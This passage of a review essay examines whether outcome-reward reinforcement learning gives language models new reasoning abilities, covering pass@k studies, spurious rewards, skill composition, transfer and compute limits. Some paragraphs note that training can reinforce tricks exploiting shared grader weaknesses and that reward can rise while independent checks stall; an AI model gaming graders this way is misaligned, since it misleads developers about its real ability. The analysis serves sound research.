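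The average of −0.5 includes large changes in both directions. For Qwen3-8B, outcome reward alone raised pass@256 on all three tests, including from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025. It did better than the curriculum on two of the three. For Llama 3.1, it lowered pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. If the Qwen3-8B figures are right, they count against the view that outcome reward never raises the score at large k.

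But some of the base models' scores are suspiciously low. One of the five is a distilled model for which DeepSeek reported 86% on AIME 2024 with a single attempt. Here it scored 0% with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. Cai and colleagues don't state how long an answer could be. If a short limit cut off most of the answers, a model could gain a great deal just by learning to finish in time. (The single-attempt scores are also inconsistent. For one model on MATH-500, one table gives 63.9% after the curriculum and another gives 46.1%.)

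### Finishing, reliability and reach

A limit on response length can greatly affect scores. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model first trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Its scores fell while it learned to compress its reasoning, and took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. When the developers doubled the limit, the average answer grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. Such a fast gain suggests that the model mainly needed more tokens for its reasoning.

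Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separates this effect from the others. An answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, so

accuracy = share of attempts that finish × share of finished attempts that are right.

A change in accuracy then has two parts:

finishing = change in the share that finish × the trained model's accuracy when it finishes

reliability = the base model's share that finish × change in accuracy when finished

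Suppose the base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 70% of those right, for an accuracy of 42%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 75% of those right, for an accuracy of 67.5%. Finishing more attempts accounts for 22.5 points of the 25.5-point gain (0.3 × 0.75), and greater reliability on finished attempts accounts for the other 3 (0.6 × 0.05). Most of the gain comes from shorter answers, though a developer might mistake it for a large improvement in reasoning.

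The third part, *reach*, is meant to capture new ability. Yang takes the problems on which the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, and adds up the trained model's success rates on them. He then subtracts the sum of the base model's success rates on problems where the trained model finished and failed all eight attempts, and divides the result by the total number of problems. He calculates finishing and reliability on the remaining problems so that nothing counts twice.

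He compared 20 publicly released models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. All 20 had trained on competition mathematics. He tested them on MATH-500 and 300 physics problems. As checks, he used 671 harder physics problems and 276 recent contest problems.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. At the limits used in training, the results on physics depended on whether the base model already had enough tokens to finish its answers. For four of the trained models, the base model often ran out, and training added an average of 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability. For the other sixteen, the base model had enough, and training added 0.2 points from finishing and 3.2 from reliability, which rose in all sixteen. One of the four was e3, which Setlur and Kumar helped to develop, and its whole gain on physics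 came from finishing.

Reach averaged 0.3 points on the main physics set and never exceeded 2.1 points for any model on any of the four sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. In most cases, the base model solved the problem when given more attempts, the trained model didn't solve it again, or the two answers differed only in form. After the check, five of the 144 still counted as solved only by the trained model. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, there were 392 cases in which only the trained model solved a problem and 457 in which only the base model did.

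He then looked for steps that the base model lacked. He used language models to compare right and wrong solutions to 40 problems that the base model solved in one to four of eight attempts. They found 26 steps that had made the difference between right and wrong solutions, and all 26 also appeared in other attempts by the base model. The base model had often written the right step and then failed to carry it through.

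#### How much eight attempts can show

Eight attempts are too few to establish that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 43% of cases. If training raises its success rate to 60%, some of that improvement will count as reach, although the model has only become more reliable. Because this error inflates reach, the low figures for reach are more convincing. But reach is a net change, so a model that learned to solve ten new problems and lost the ability to solve ten old ones would score close to zero.

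The main physics set is also limited because it contains only problems that one 8-billion-parameter model could solve at least sometimes. This excludes many problems where new ability could show. The harder physics set has no such filter, and reach there was at most 1.8 points.

The definition also leaves out problems that the base model never got right but sometimes failed to finish. These problems account for a tenth to a third of the gain. For *ProRL v2*, a later version of Nvidia's long training run, counting them as unsolved would raise reach to 6.7 points. Yang treats them as a matter of behaviour, partly because the base model's attempts nearly always contain the deciding step. But even with 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the trained models got right. Two of the five successes that held up also came from *ProRL v2*, so there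 is still a case for longer training. Across the models, though, Yang found almost no link between the number of training steps and reach.

His paper is a single-author preprint, and language models did much of the reading. It covers only models that already wrote long reasoning before the training under study, and many of them had learned to do so by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Some of what counts here as the base model's own ability may therefore have come from earlier outcome-reward training of a larger model.

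### A few different choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places in a solution where training makes the difference. Outcome reward had raised the pass@1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write new solutions and, at each step, compared its most likely next token with the trained model's. When the two tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's choice. Otherwise, the base model continued on its own.

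The program stepped in at only about 4% of tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the gain from training. The trained model always began its solutions with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the rest of the gain. Using the base model's own most probable token at the points of disagreement didn't either, giving 14.7%.

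The researchers also tried to sharpen the base model directly, without reward. They used *power sampling*, which raises each solution's probability to a power, in this case the fourth, so a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points but gave no consistent gain on AIME, where the answers are much longer. "Sharpening" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what outcome reward does, because outcome reward favours correct solutions, which need not be the ones the base model found most likely.

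The mixture of the two models also solved more problems within 256 attempts than the trained model, 67.5% compared with 61.4%. At least some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found is therefore avoidable.

These results are consistent with both views. The base model writes 96% of the text, which suggests that it already had most of the ability. But 4% of an average solution is about 250 tokens. If the base model would have picked each of them with probability 0.3, it would have picked all 250 about once in 10^131 attempts. Most of them probably don't matter, and other choices would often work as well, so the true odds of a correct solution are far better. Still, a model can be capable of every step in a solution and almost never produce them all in one attempt.

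### Changes inside the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the same *sparse autoencoder* to a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 13 stages of its training. This tool breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Only about ten features changed much. Those that grew stronger responded to things like arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas.

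Much of the improvement was in how the model formatted its answers. The reward required a particular format. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to follow that format, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when they didn't. Artificially strengthening the same features in the base model produced about the same improvement as training.

After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy ignoring format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues consider this a modest but real gain in reasoning. The earlier apparent plateau came from a learning rate that shrank over time.

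They also took 29 grade-school problems that another model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the base model had failed only when it always chose its most likely token. With ordinary sampling, it already solved these problems in 23.5% of attempts, so 64 attempts were almost certain to be enough.

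Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised a base model's score on grade-school math problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% that the trained model scored without examples. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the base model's score from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. The base model seems to have already had most of the ability it needed for the easy problems, but on the hard ones examples recovered only about a third of the gain from training.

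### Rewards that say nothing about the answer

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, even a bad reward might improve its performance. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4.

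A random reward gives no step an advantage on average, so it shouldn't push the policy in any particular direction. Shao and colleagues traced the effect to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. Clipping tends to reinforce what the model already does often. This model often solved mathematics problems by writing code in its reasoning (without running it), and did better when it did so. Code appeared in about 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, even when the reward was random.

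The same rewards produced little or no improvement in Llama models and in OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. These models had no useful habit of this kind to strengthen.

So a rise in the score after training with correct rewards doesn't show that the rewards caused it. On this model, only about 8 of the 29 points seem to depend on the reward being right. Many of the studies in this debate use Qwen models, so reward may explain less of their gains than it appears to. To attribute a gain to outcome reward, researchers need a comparison run with random rewards, and preferably more than one family of models.

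### When is a success too rare to count?

A base model gives every text a probability above zero, so its distribution in some sense includes every solution, including proofs that nobody has found. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but note that the base models in their tests needed only 128 or 1,024. This is a fair answer for the problems they tested, but it makes ability a matter of degree, and how many attempts to allow depends on the purpose.

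For someone who has to rely on the model's first answer, a rise in success rate from 1% to 60% is, for practical purposes, a new ability. We wouldn't normally say that a student can solve a problem if she gets it right once in a hundred tries and can't tell which try it was. If attempts are cheap and a reliable grader can pick out the correct one, the same rise mostly saves money.

The natural cut-off for judging whether outcome reward can produce general problem-solving ability is the number of attempts made during training, which was about 5.3 million for R1-Zero. If the base model would solve a new problem within that many attempts, sampling and checking would have been enough, and training reduced the search needed for later problems. If it would not, but the trained model solves the problem regularly, training built up something that the same amount of blind search would have missed.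 Like the lock with two buttons, a 20-step solution with even odds at each step takes about a million attempts, and a 40-step one takes about a trillion. Every step in both solutions would pass Yang's check for steps that the base model already writes.

By this standard, outcome reward has probably given models abilities beyond the base model's on some puzzles. One example is the large star network that Prakash and Buvanesh's model could solve only after practising on smaller ones. *ProRL* reports similar cases. In mathematics, most of the gains measured so far in openly available models look like sharpening and better use of the token limit. This may be because pretraining had already covered so much mathematics, or because the reinforcement learning was short.

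A convincing test would start with a base model whose training data are known and contain no text from models trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers would give it new problems whose answers are nearly impossible to guess, allow it long responses, and keep the problems that it fails a million times in a row. They would then train one copy on other, easier problems with outcome reward only, and another copy with random rewards. If only the first copy then solved a good share of the kept problems in most of its attempts, outcome reward would have created an ability that sampling the base model could not supply. If long runs of this kind, in several domains, improved results only on problems that the base model already sometimes solved, the sceptics would be right about the method itself and not just its current versions. Just testing the base model on a hundred problems would take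 a hundred million attempts, about 19 times as many as R1-Zero made in training, so researchers would probably have to use a small model.

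## Does the ability carry over to tasks that were never rewarded?

The test of transfer closest to the training tasks is a new combination of skills the model already has. Harder tests use problems that need a strategy no training task required, or whole subjects left out of training. Most of the controlled experiments test combinations, because researchers who use made-up skills know exactly what a model has practised.

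### Combining functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using functions that transform strings of letters. They define a skill as the ability to work out f(x) from x. Suppose f reverses a string and g doubles its first letter. Then f turns "cat" into "tac", and g turns "tac" into "ttac".

Yuan and colleagues first taught a model individual functions through supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. They then gave it outcome reward on nested functions and tested it on combinations they had withheld. The model learned to solve new pairs and did better on chains of more than two functions, which it had never practised. (The test data on the Hugging Face page for *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* include up to eight nested functions.) The ability to combine even carried over to a different task, provided the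 model already knew that task's separate skills. Supervised training on the same data had none of these effects. The researchers conclude that a model can learn a new skill from outcome reward by combining old ones.

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the same 24 functions and added rules for passing results between steps. For instance, the third step of a problem might receive only the first step's output, or the first two outputs joined together. They trained a model on worked solutions and then with outcome reward. In one version, they left four of the functions out of the worked solutions but included them in the outcome-reward training. The table gives accuracy on three-step problems.

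| Worked solutions cover | Stage | Practised combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | Supervised | 83% | 22% |
| All functions | Then outcome reward | 98% | 55% |
| All but four functions | Supervised | 84% | 15% |
| All but four functions | Then outcome reward | 96% | 36% |

Imitation had mostly taught the model particular combinations. Outcome reward helped most on new combinations and only partly made up for the missing functions. In another comparison, the model did best on new combinations when the imitation and reward stages had none in common, so practice with outcome reward seems to be most useful on combinations that the worked solutions don't show. However, the reward stage was added after imitation, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

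In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5, 7 and 2, one can make 40 as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2), or 28 as 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)). Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and expressions of unfamiliar shapes. The models learned balanced expressions, like the one for 40, before lopsided ones, and stayed unreliable on those that nest towards the right, like the one for 28. This may be because a model writing from left to right has to commit to the 3 before it has written the rest.

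### Better steps, longer chains

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can learn to solve long problems just by getting better at single steps. As with the two-button lock, the chance of solving the whole problem is the product of the chances of getting each step right. In a five-step problem, raising the chance per step from 30% to 70% raises the success rate from 0.24% to 17%.

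Researchers tested this with four invented notations for algebra. In one, letters stand for numbers starting with A as 0, and addition wraps around after Z, so combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. Every training problem had a single operation, while the 800 test problems had two to five. Of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and the average success rate in that 22.6% was about 60%. Success rates on whole problems also correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

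Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they count a model as unable to solve a problem if it fails in all 128 attempts. That definition is generous, since a model that succeeds 0.24% of the time has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their argument is much stronger for longer problems. With 20 steps, raising p, the chance of getting each step right, from 0.3 to 0.95 increases the success rate from about one in 29 billion to 36%.

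The same training improved Llama and Gemma models most on operations they had been bad at, but made them less accurate on some they had mastered. Outcome reward raises the average score over the training problems, so gains on many problems can outweigh losses on a few.

### When separate skills are not enough

Multiplying step probabilities assumes that the model can already pass the result of one step to the next. Kong and colleagues tested a model that had trouble doing this, a supervised model that solved only 4.8% of new four-function problems. It solved 14.8% after 300 training steps with outcome reward on single functions, and 42.6% after the same number on three-function problems. When they removed eight functions from the second stage of training and put them back only as single-function problems, the model still did poorly on deep combinations that used them. Putting them back inside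 combinations largely fixed this.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same imbalance in tasks with data structures, which are ways for programs to organise information. In a single-operation task, a model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0. A composed task might add two more steps, deleting position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which leaves [2, 5, 4, 3]. Models trained on single operations often got better at them but improved little on composed tasks. Models trained on composed tasks improved on those and usually did about as well on single operations as models trained only on single operations.

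The gap grew when the operations alternated between insertion and deletion. It was largest when the solution had to split into branches and combine their results later. In that setting, the models performed almost perfectly on single operations. But as composed tasks got longer, the models trained only on single operations soon fell to near zero, and even those trained on composed tasks got much worse. A pilot study in which models had to call software tools gave a similar result.

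He and colleagues also derived a limit on how often a model trained on single operations can fail:

failure rate on composed tasks ≤ C × ε,

where ε is its error rate on single-operation problems drawn as in training. To get C, take each situation that a model meets while solving a composed task correctly. Divide the average number of times the situation comes up per task by its share of the single-operation problems. C is the largest of these ratios.

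Suppose inserting into a list just after a deletion makes up 1% of the single-operation problems but occurs five times in each composed task, and no other situation has a higher ratio of the two. Then C is 5/0.01 = 500. A model that makes mistakes in 10% of those cases and nowhere else has an ε of only 0.1%, but it will fail 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of the composed tasks. The formula allows up to 50%. Transfer from composed tasks to single operations is easier, because a model that reliably solves composed tasks must at least get their first steps right.

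*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a more severe limit. Its problems chain calculations in a finite field, a number system in which arithmetic wraps around. Outcome reward on problems with three to five parts helped considerably if the earlier worked solutions had included two-part problems, but otherwise didn't help at all, even though the model could do each calculation separately.

The paper acknowledges that this appears to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' result, in which the model had learned only separate functions before the reward stage. This may be because their reward stage included problems with two functions, while the paper's started with three-part problems. A model that has never combined anything may occasionally solve a two-part problem by chance, but almost never one with three or more parts.

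### What the base model predicts

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, asks whether we can predict which of these results will occur, and distinguishes three situations. If the base model sometimes solves the whole task, reward can make it do so reliably. If it knows the parts but never combines them successfully, it may first need examples of combinations. If it lacks one of the parts, someone has to teach it that part.

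The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48215 gives 82154 and then 12154. Each test problem had two to four operations and used both F and G. Qu prepared six versions of each of three small models, with different supervised training, and then gave all 18 the same reinforcement learning. These are four of the six versions of Qwen3-1.7B:

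| Supervised training | Accuracy on F alone / G alone | pass@64 before | pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 100% / 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G | 100% / 100% | 0% | 0% |
| F, G and 100 combinations | 100% / 100% | 18% | 45% |
| F, G and 300 combinations | 100% / 100% | 89% | 99% |

Qu doesn't report how accurate the predictions were, but this can be calculated from the results for all 18 models. The rule "training helps only if pass@64 was above zero" is right for 17 of them, and the rule "training helps only if the model can do both F and G" is right for 13. Both rules were fitted to these results, so the counts probably overstate how accurate the rules would be on new models. Qu also doesn't claim that testing the separate skills adds anything to testing whole solutions.

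The exception to the first rule was a version of Gemma that solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, yet training still raised its pass@1 to 48%. The model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, and these rare successes were apparently enough for learning to start. Testing skills separately can also be misleading. Models that had seen G only inside 300 combinations used it correctly in some of them, but almost always failed when given G alone.

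These models and tasks were tiny. The grader also required every intermediate string to be correct, which is stricter than outcome reward, although each attempt still received only one score. Natural problems are harder to diagnose because there are often several ways to divide a solution into skills.

### Strategies that no training task called for

*OMEGA* (2025) uses mathematics problems to test separately whether models can recombine known steps and whether they can find a new approach, which is harder. Models did poorly on both. After reinforcement learning on individual skills, they often scored above 69% on those skills but almost always failed problems that required two of them together. Combining skills worked only when they were conceptually similar and the joint training had reinforced them enough. On problems that needed a new kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most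 settings.

*RL Grokking Recipe* found better transfer in programming. A model that had learned to write simulations of moving objects could handle changed versions of its tasks, with smaller gains on the harder ones, and could combine two kinds of simulation it had learned separately. The paper suggests that combining skills is easier in code because a program can often join two modules without changing either, while combining two mathematical techniques may take an idea that belongs to neither. But the programming model's success rate stayed near zero when the objects moved in a qualitatively new way, such as along repeating paths.

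He and colleagues also gave their models tasks that needed skills missing from training, such as organising points in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a data structure. Training on composed tasks helped only modestly. We would expect this from the policy gradient, because a strategy that is never rewarded in training can become more common only if it shares something with strategies that are.

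### From mathematics to other subjects

Developers who train a model on mathematics often hope that the reasoning will help with other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open models that were strong at mathematics on other kinds of reasoning, including science, programming and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation. Only some of the models had also improved in other areas.

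That study and others have linked the difference to the training method, a view often summed up as "reinforcement learning (RL) generalises, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) memorises". Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-examined this view in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B with outcome reward on mathematics problems alone. Its average score rose from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve tests of general reasoning.

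It is odd that the improvement was larger outside mathematics. Scores on some of the individual tests suggest a reason.

| Test | Base model | After outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 9.2 | 45.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 10.9 | 42.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 23.3 | 50.1 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 40.1 | 43.6 |
| GroundCocoa (choices under several conditions) | 34.7 | 34.8 |

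Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten possible answers, so random guessing would score about 10. The base model could probably answer more questions correctly than its score of 9.2 suggests, but didn't put its answers in a form the scoring program could read. If so, much of the 36-point gain came from learning to use that form. On the last two tests, where the base model started well above 30, the gains were 3.5 points and 0.1. Planning may be a real case of transfer, but the average gain of ten points is weak evidence that training on mathematics teaches general reasoning.

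### Reward compared with imitation

Hou and colleagues then asked whether supervised training would do as well if given as much data. In supervised training, a model usually sees one correct solution per problem, while in their reinforcement learning run it made eight attempts at each. With one solution per problem, supervised training matched outcome reward in mathematics but fell behind on general reasoning. When they supplied as many correct solutions as the reinforcement learning run had produced, about 39,000, the gap nearly closed. It disappeared when they also added about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers, perhaps because many of these still contained good steps.

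The best supervised model did better than the model trained with outcome reward, but 90% of its training data came from that model and the other 10% from a larger one. Its success therefore shows that a model can gain the benefits of outcome reward by imitating another model's solutions, but not that anyone could have obtained those solutions without reward. Formatting may also have affected the comparison, since one of the supervised models scored only 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, far below what guessing would score.

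The researchers think rare solution methods explain why more data helped. They had a language model label the methods in the training solutions and found 138, most of them uncommon. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on these datasets used those methods more often, and successfully, on other subjects.

They also analysed a very small transformer, in which outcome reward spreads probability evenly over all correct methods, while imitation mostly teaches the common ones. This doesn't fit well with Yue and colleagues' finding that outcome reward makes a model's solutions less varied. The results probably differ because the small transformer starts out equally likely to use each method and learns from exact averages. A real model starts out much more likely to use some methods than others and learns from a few attempts at a time, so the method it already uses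 most gets most of the training.

A narrow set of worked solutions may also explain some of the largest reported advantages of outcome reward. He et al. compared the two methods using worked solutions generated from fixed templates. The supervised model did well on problems of the size it had trained on but much worse on larger ones, while the performance of the model trained with outcome reward dropped less.

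In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found smaller differences on four standard tests of combining known parts. In one test, a model that has seen "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" has to carry out "jump twice and turn left". On commands longer than those in training, a Llama model scored 11.9% after supervised training and 18.5% after outcome reward. On a test of turning sentences into logical formulas, it scored 81.1% after supervised training and 83.9% after outcome reward. The runs with outcome reward began with a supervised stage because learning from scratch was unstable. With many attempts per problem, the supervised models did about as well as those trained with outcome reward, so on these tests reward mainly made the first answer more reliable.

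Fu and Liu also tried a more detailed reward that gave partial credit for using the right parts and for arranging them in the right pattern. It raised the Llama model's score on long commands to 23.4%, but across all the tests it did about as well as the plain right-or-wrong reward. In this setting, at least, the model didn't need separate credit for the parts to get better at combining them.

### Why a variety of tasks should help

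The policy gradient gives a reason to expect general methods from varied training. Suppose training mixes several equally common tasks, and a habit has the same probability p in all of them. If q1 and q0 are again the success rates with and without the habit, the gradient on its log-odds is

p(1 − p) × the average of (q1 − q0) over the tasks.

Suppose checking one's work raises the success rate by 5 percentage points on every task. A trick, such as always answering with the largest number in the question, raises it by 60 points on one task and does nothing on the others. If training uses only that task, it favours the trick over checking by a factor of 12. With 100 tasks, the trick's average benefit falls to 0.6 points while checking's stays at 5, so training favours checking by a factor of about eight. The two average benefits are equal at 12 tasks. If the trick also lowers the success rate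 by one point on each of the other 99 tasks, its average effect is negative and training discourages it.

The argument depends on the model treating all the tasks alike. A large network can often tell tasks apart, so it could learn to use the trick only where it works. Variety would still slow the learning of the trick, because fewer attempts would go to each task where it works, but training would not tend to remove it. Averaging across tasks also works against skills that are valuable but rarely needed, which may be partly why the Llama and Gemma models lost some of theirs. If many graders share a weakness, a habit that exploits it earns reward on many tasks, so training reinforces that habit just as it reinforces checking.

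Some earlier results fit the argument. Prakash and Buvanesh's model learned to solve large networks when trained on a mixture of sizes, but not when trained on two-branch networks alone. Variety wasn't enough in Ran-Milo and colleagues' experiment, where a model trained on a mixture of three hard levels still guessed. Averaging over tasks can favour a useful habit only if the habit makes a noticeable difference on at least some of them.

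### Many generated tasks, one agent

The best-known attempt to get general ability from varied tasks is DeepMind's XLand (2021), a simulated three-dimensional world that generates its own landscapes and games. The goals combine simple relations between objects and players, such as being near a purple sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight. After practising on millions of tasks, agents could make progress in most games they had never played, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When an agent didn't know what to do, it often moved objects around until it happened to reach the goal, a crude method that works in many games.

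DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, introduced in 2023, trained in a larger version of XLand, where objects could turn into other objects according to rules that were sometimes hidden. It had several tries at each task, and success in later tries often depended on what it had found out earlier, so training favoured experimenting and remembering the results. On new tasks designed by people, it improved within a few tries, about as quickly as human players did.

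Both agents were general only within XLand. The new tasks used the same kinds of objects, relations and physics as the training tasks, and none required algebra or language. The agents also received reward at every moment their goal was met, so the evidence is more about simple reward in varied tasks than about a single score at the end of a task.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey similar efforts with language models in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. In some, one model sets problems of suitable difficulty for another to solve. In others, programs build working software environments or propose tasks from live applications. According to the survey, such practice is useful only if the tasks remain varied, solvable and relevant. A problem-setter that keeps producing versions of the same task, for example, adds little variety.

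For language models, there is still little evidence that training on varied tasks produces general methods. Nvidia's *ProRL* run covered five kinds of task, but it was also unusually long, so its gains could have come from the variety or the length. The composition studies show transfer between closely related problems, and the mathematics studies trained models on a single subject. None of these studies varied the number of kinds of task while keeping the total number of attempts fixed.

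## What this implies for the growth of capabilities

Even if developers keep training models on outcomes with more compute every year, progress could slow because of the base model, the supply of suitable tasks, the limits of what graders can assess, or the cost of training. Each of these limits should show up differently in a developer's records.

| Limit | What the records would show | What would restart progress |
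|---|---|---|
| Base model | Scores level off despite new tasks and more attempts, at a height that depends on pretraining | A better pretrained model |
| Supply of tasks | In nearly every group, all attempts succeed or all fail | New tasks that the model solves some of the time |
| Graders | Reward keeps rising while independent checks of the same work stall or get worse | Graders that accept fewer false successes or cover more kinds of task |
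| Compute | Scores keep rising, but each further point costs much more than the last | More compute or a more efficient algorithm |

Because the limits overlap, a developer whose model never solves a task may need either a better base model or easier practice tasks, and might have to try both to find out which.

The clearest measurements of the base model's influence come from chess. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes small language models that were pretrained on records of human games, then trained on puzzles. The last stage used an outcome reward of 1 if every move of the solution was right and 0 otherwise. How well a model predicted human moves after pretraining also predicted its puzzle accuracy after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games improved faster during reinforcement learning,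 so pretraining affected the rate of improvement as well as the starting point. A language model with a billion parameters, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

Pretraining isn't always the best use of extra compute. For the smallest model in that comparison, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. But with 16 attempts per puzzle, the larger models gained little from reward, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Most of the runs ended well before scores levelled off, so they show that the base model matters but not where it would stop progress.

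A fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as a model improves. When a model solves a problem half the time, nearly every group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures. At a 99% success rate, only about 15% of groups do, and the model learns nothing from the rest. Developers can let a model generate new tasks, but those tasks also need a grader. In the survey cited in the previous section, Yang and colleagues warn that a model, its task generator and its grader may adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stalls or declines. They recommend measuring the model's ability, the accuracy of the feedback and the quality of the tasks separately.

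Compute may become a limit long before scores stop rising. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from published results for OpenAI's reasoning models that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute (the computing a model does when it answers). If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, a tenfold increase in training compute raises them half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

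### How much a grade can teach

Karpathy's complaint about supervision through a straw gives one reason to expect high costs. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its pass-fail grade carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.011 bits at 0.1%, however long the attempt.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses this argument to explain an experimental result. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and columns, the smallest addition, called rank 1, has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full table. Small additions ran out of capacity in supervised training on large datasets, but in reinforcement learning on mathematics, rank 1 did as well as training the whole model.

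One of these runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so its grades carried at most 320,000 bits. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.66 megabytes. The experiment is a loose test of the argument, however. The rank-1 addition had 3 million parameters, and at 16 bits each they could store about 150 times as much as the first run's grades supplied, so the experiment's success doesn't show how much the model absorbed.

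*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a model late in pretraining can still learn about 3 bits from each token. With outcome reward, a reasoning attempt of more than 10,000 tokens yields at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents whose attempts run to a million tokens, the information per token is on the order of a millionth of that in pretraining.

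These are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord acknowledges, and much of what pretraining teaches is of little use. A constant disadvantage also wouldn't make progress slow down. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times the compute, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic chart but be just as steep. On this argument, progress would slow only if each unit of compute yielded less and less information. That could well happen, because developers train models on longer tasks as they improve, and each grade then requires more tokens.

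A curriculum can also change how much information each grade provides. On the two-button lock, grading random presses provides about 0.00002 bits per attempt, but when practice starts one press from the end, each attempt provides a full bit.

#### Few bits, well aimed

A small number of bits can also improve a model a lot. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose author labels it speculative, notes that reinforcement learning on language models sometimes produces strong gains in as few as ten steps. It argues that pretraining supplies a huge number of bits, mostly about things like the wording of the next sentence, while every bit of a grade is about success at the task.

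The experiment with "Alright" makes this easier to believe. That one opening word gave the base model about a third of the improvement from reinforcement learning, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 takes only about 17 bits of information.

On this account, reward works well when the model needs only a small, precise change. It can't efficiently teach a language from scratch, which is how the post explains the growing importance of *mid-training*. In mid-training, developers continue pretraining on text that resembles the behaviour they want, so that some attempts succeed when reinforcement learning begins. Ineffable Intelligence hopes to build a learner without pretraining, which would have to get the knowledge that pretraining provides from somewhere else.

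An agent could also learn from information that the final grade leaves out, such as an error message from a program it runs or the contents of a web page it opens. The policy gradient uses these observations only as context for the agent's actions. An algorithm could also train the agent to predict them, and then it would learn something even from failed attempts. Sutton's plan for an agent that learns to predict the results of its own behaviour takes this approach.

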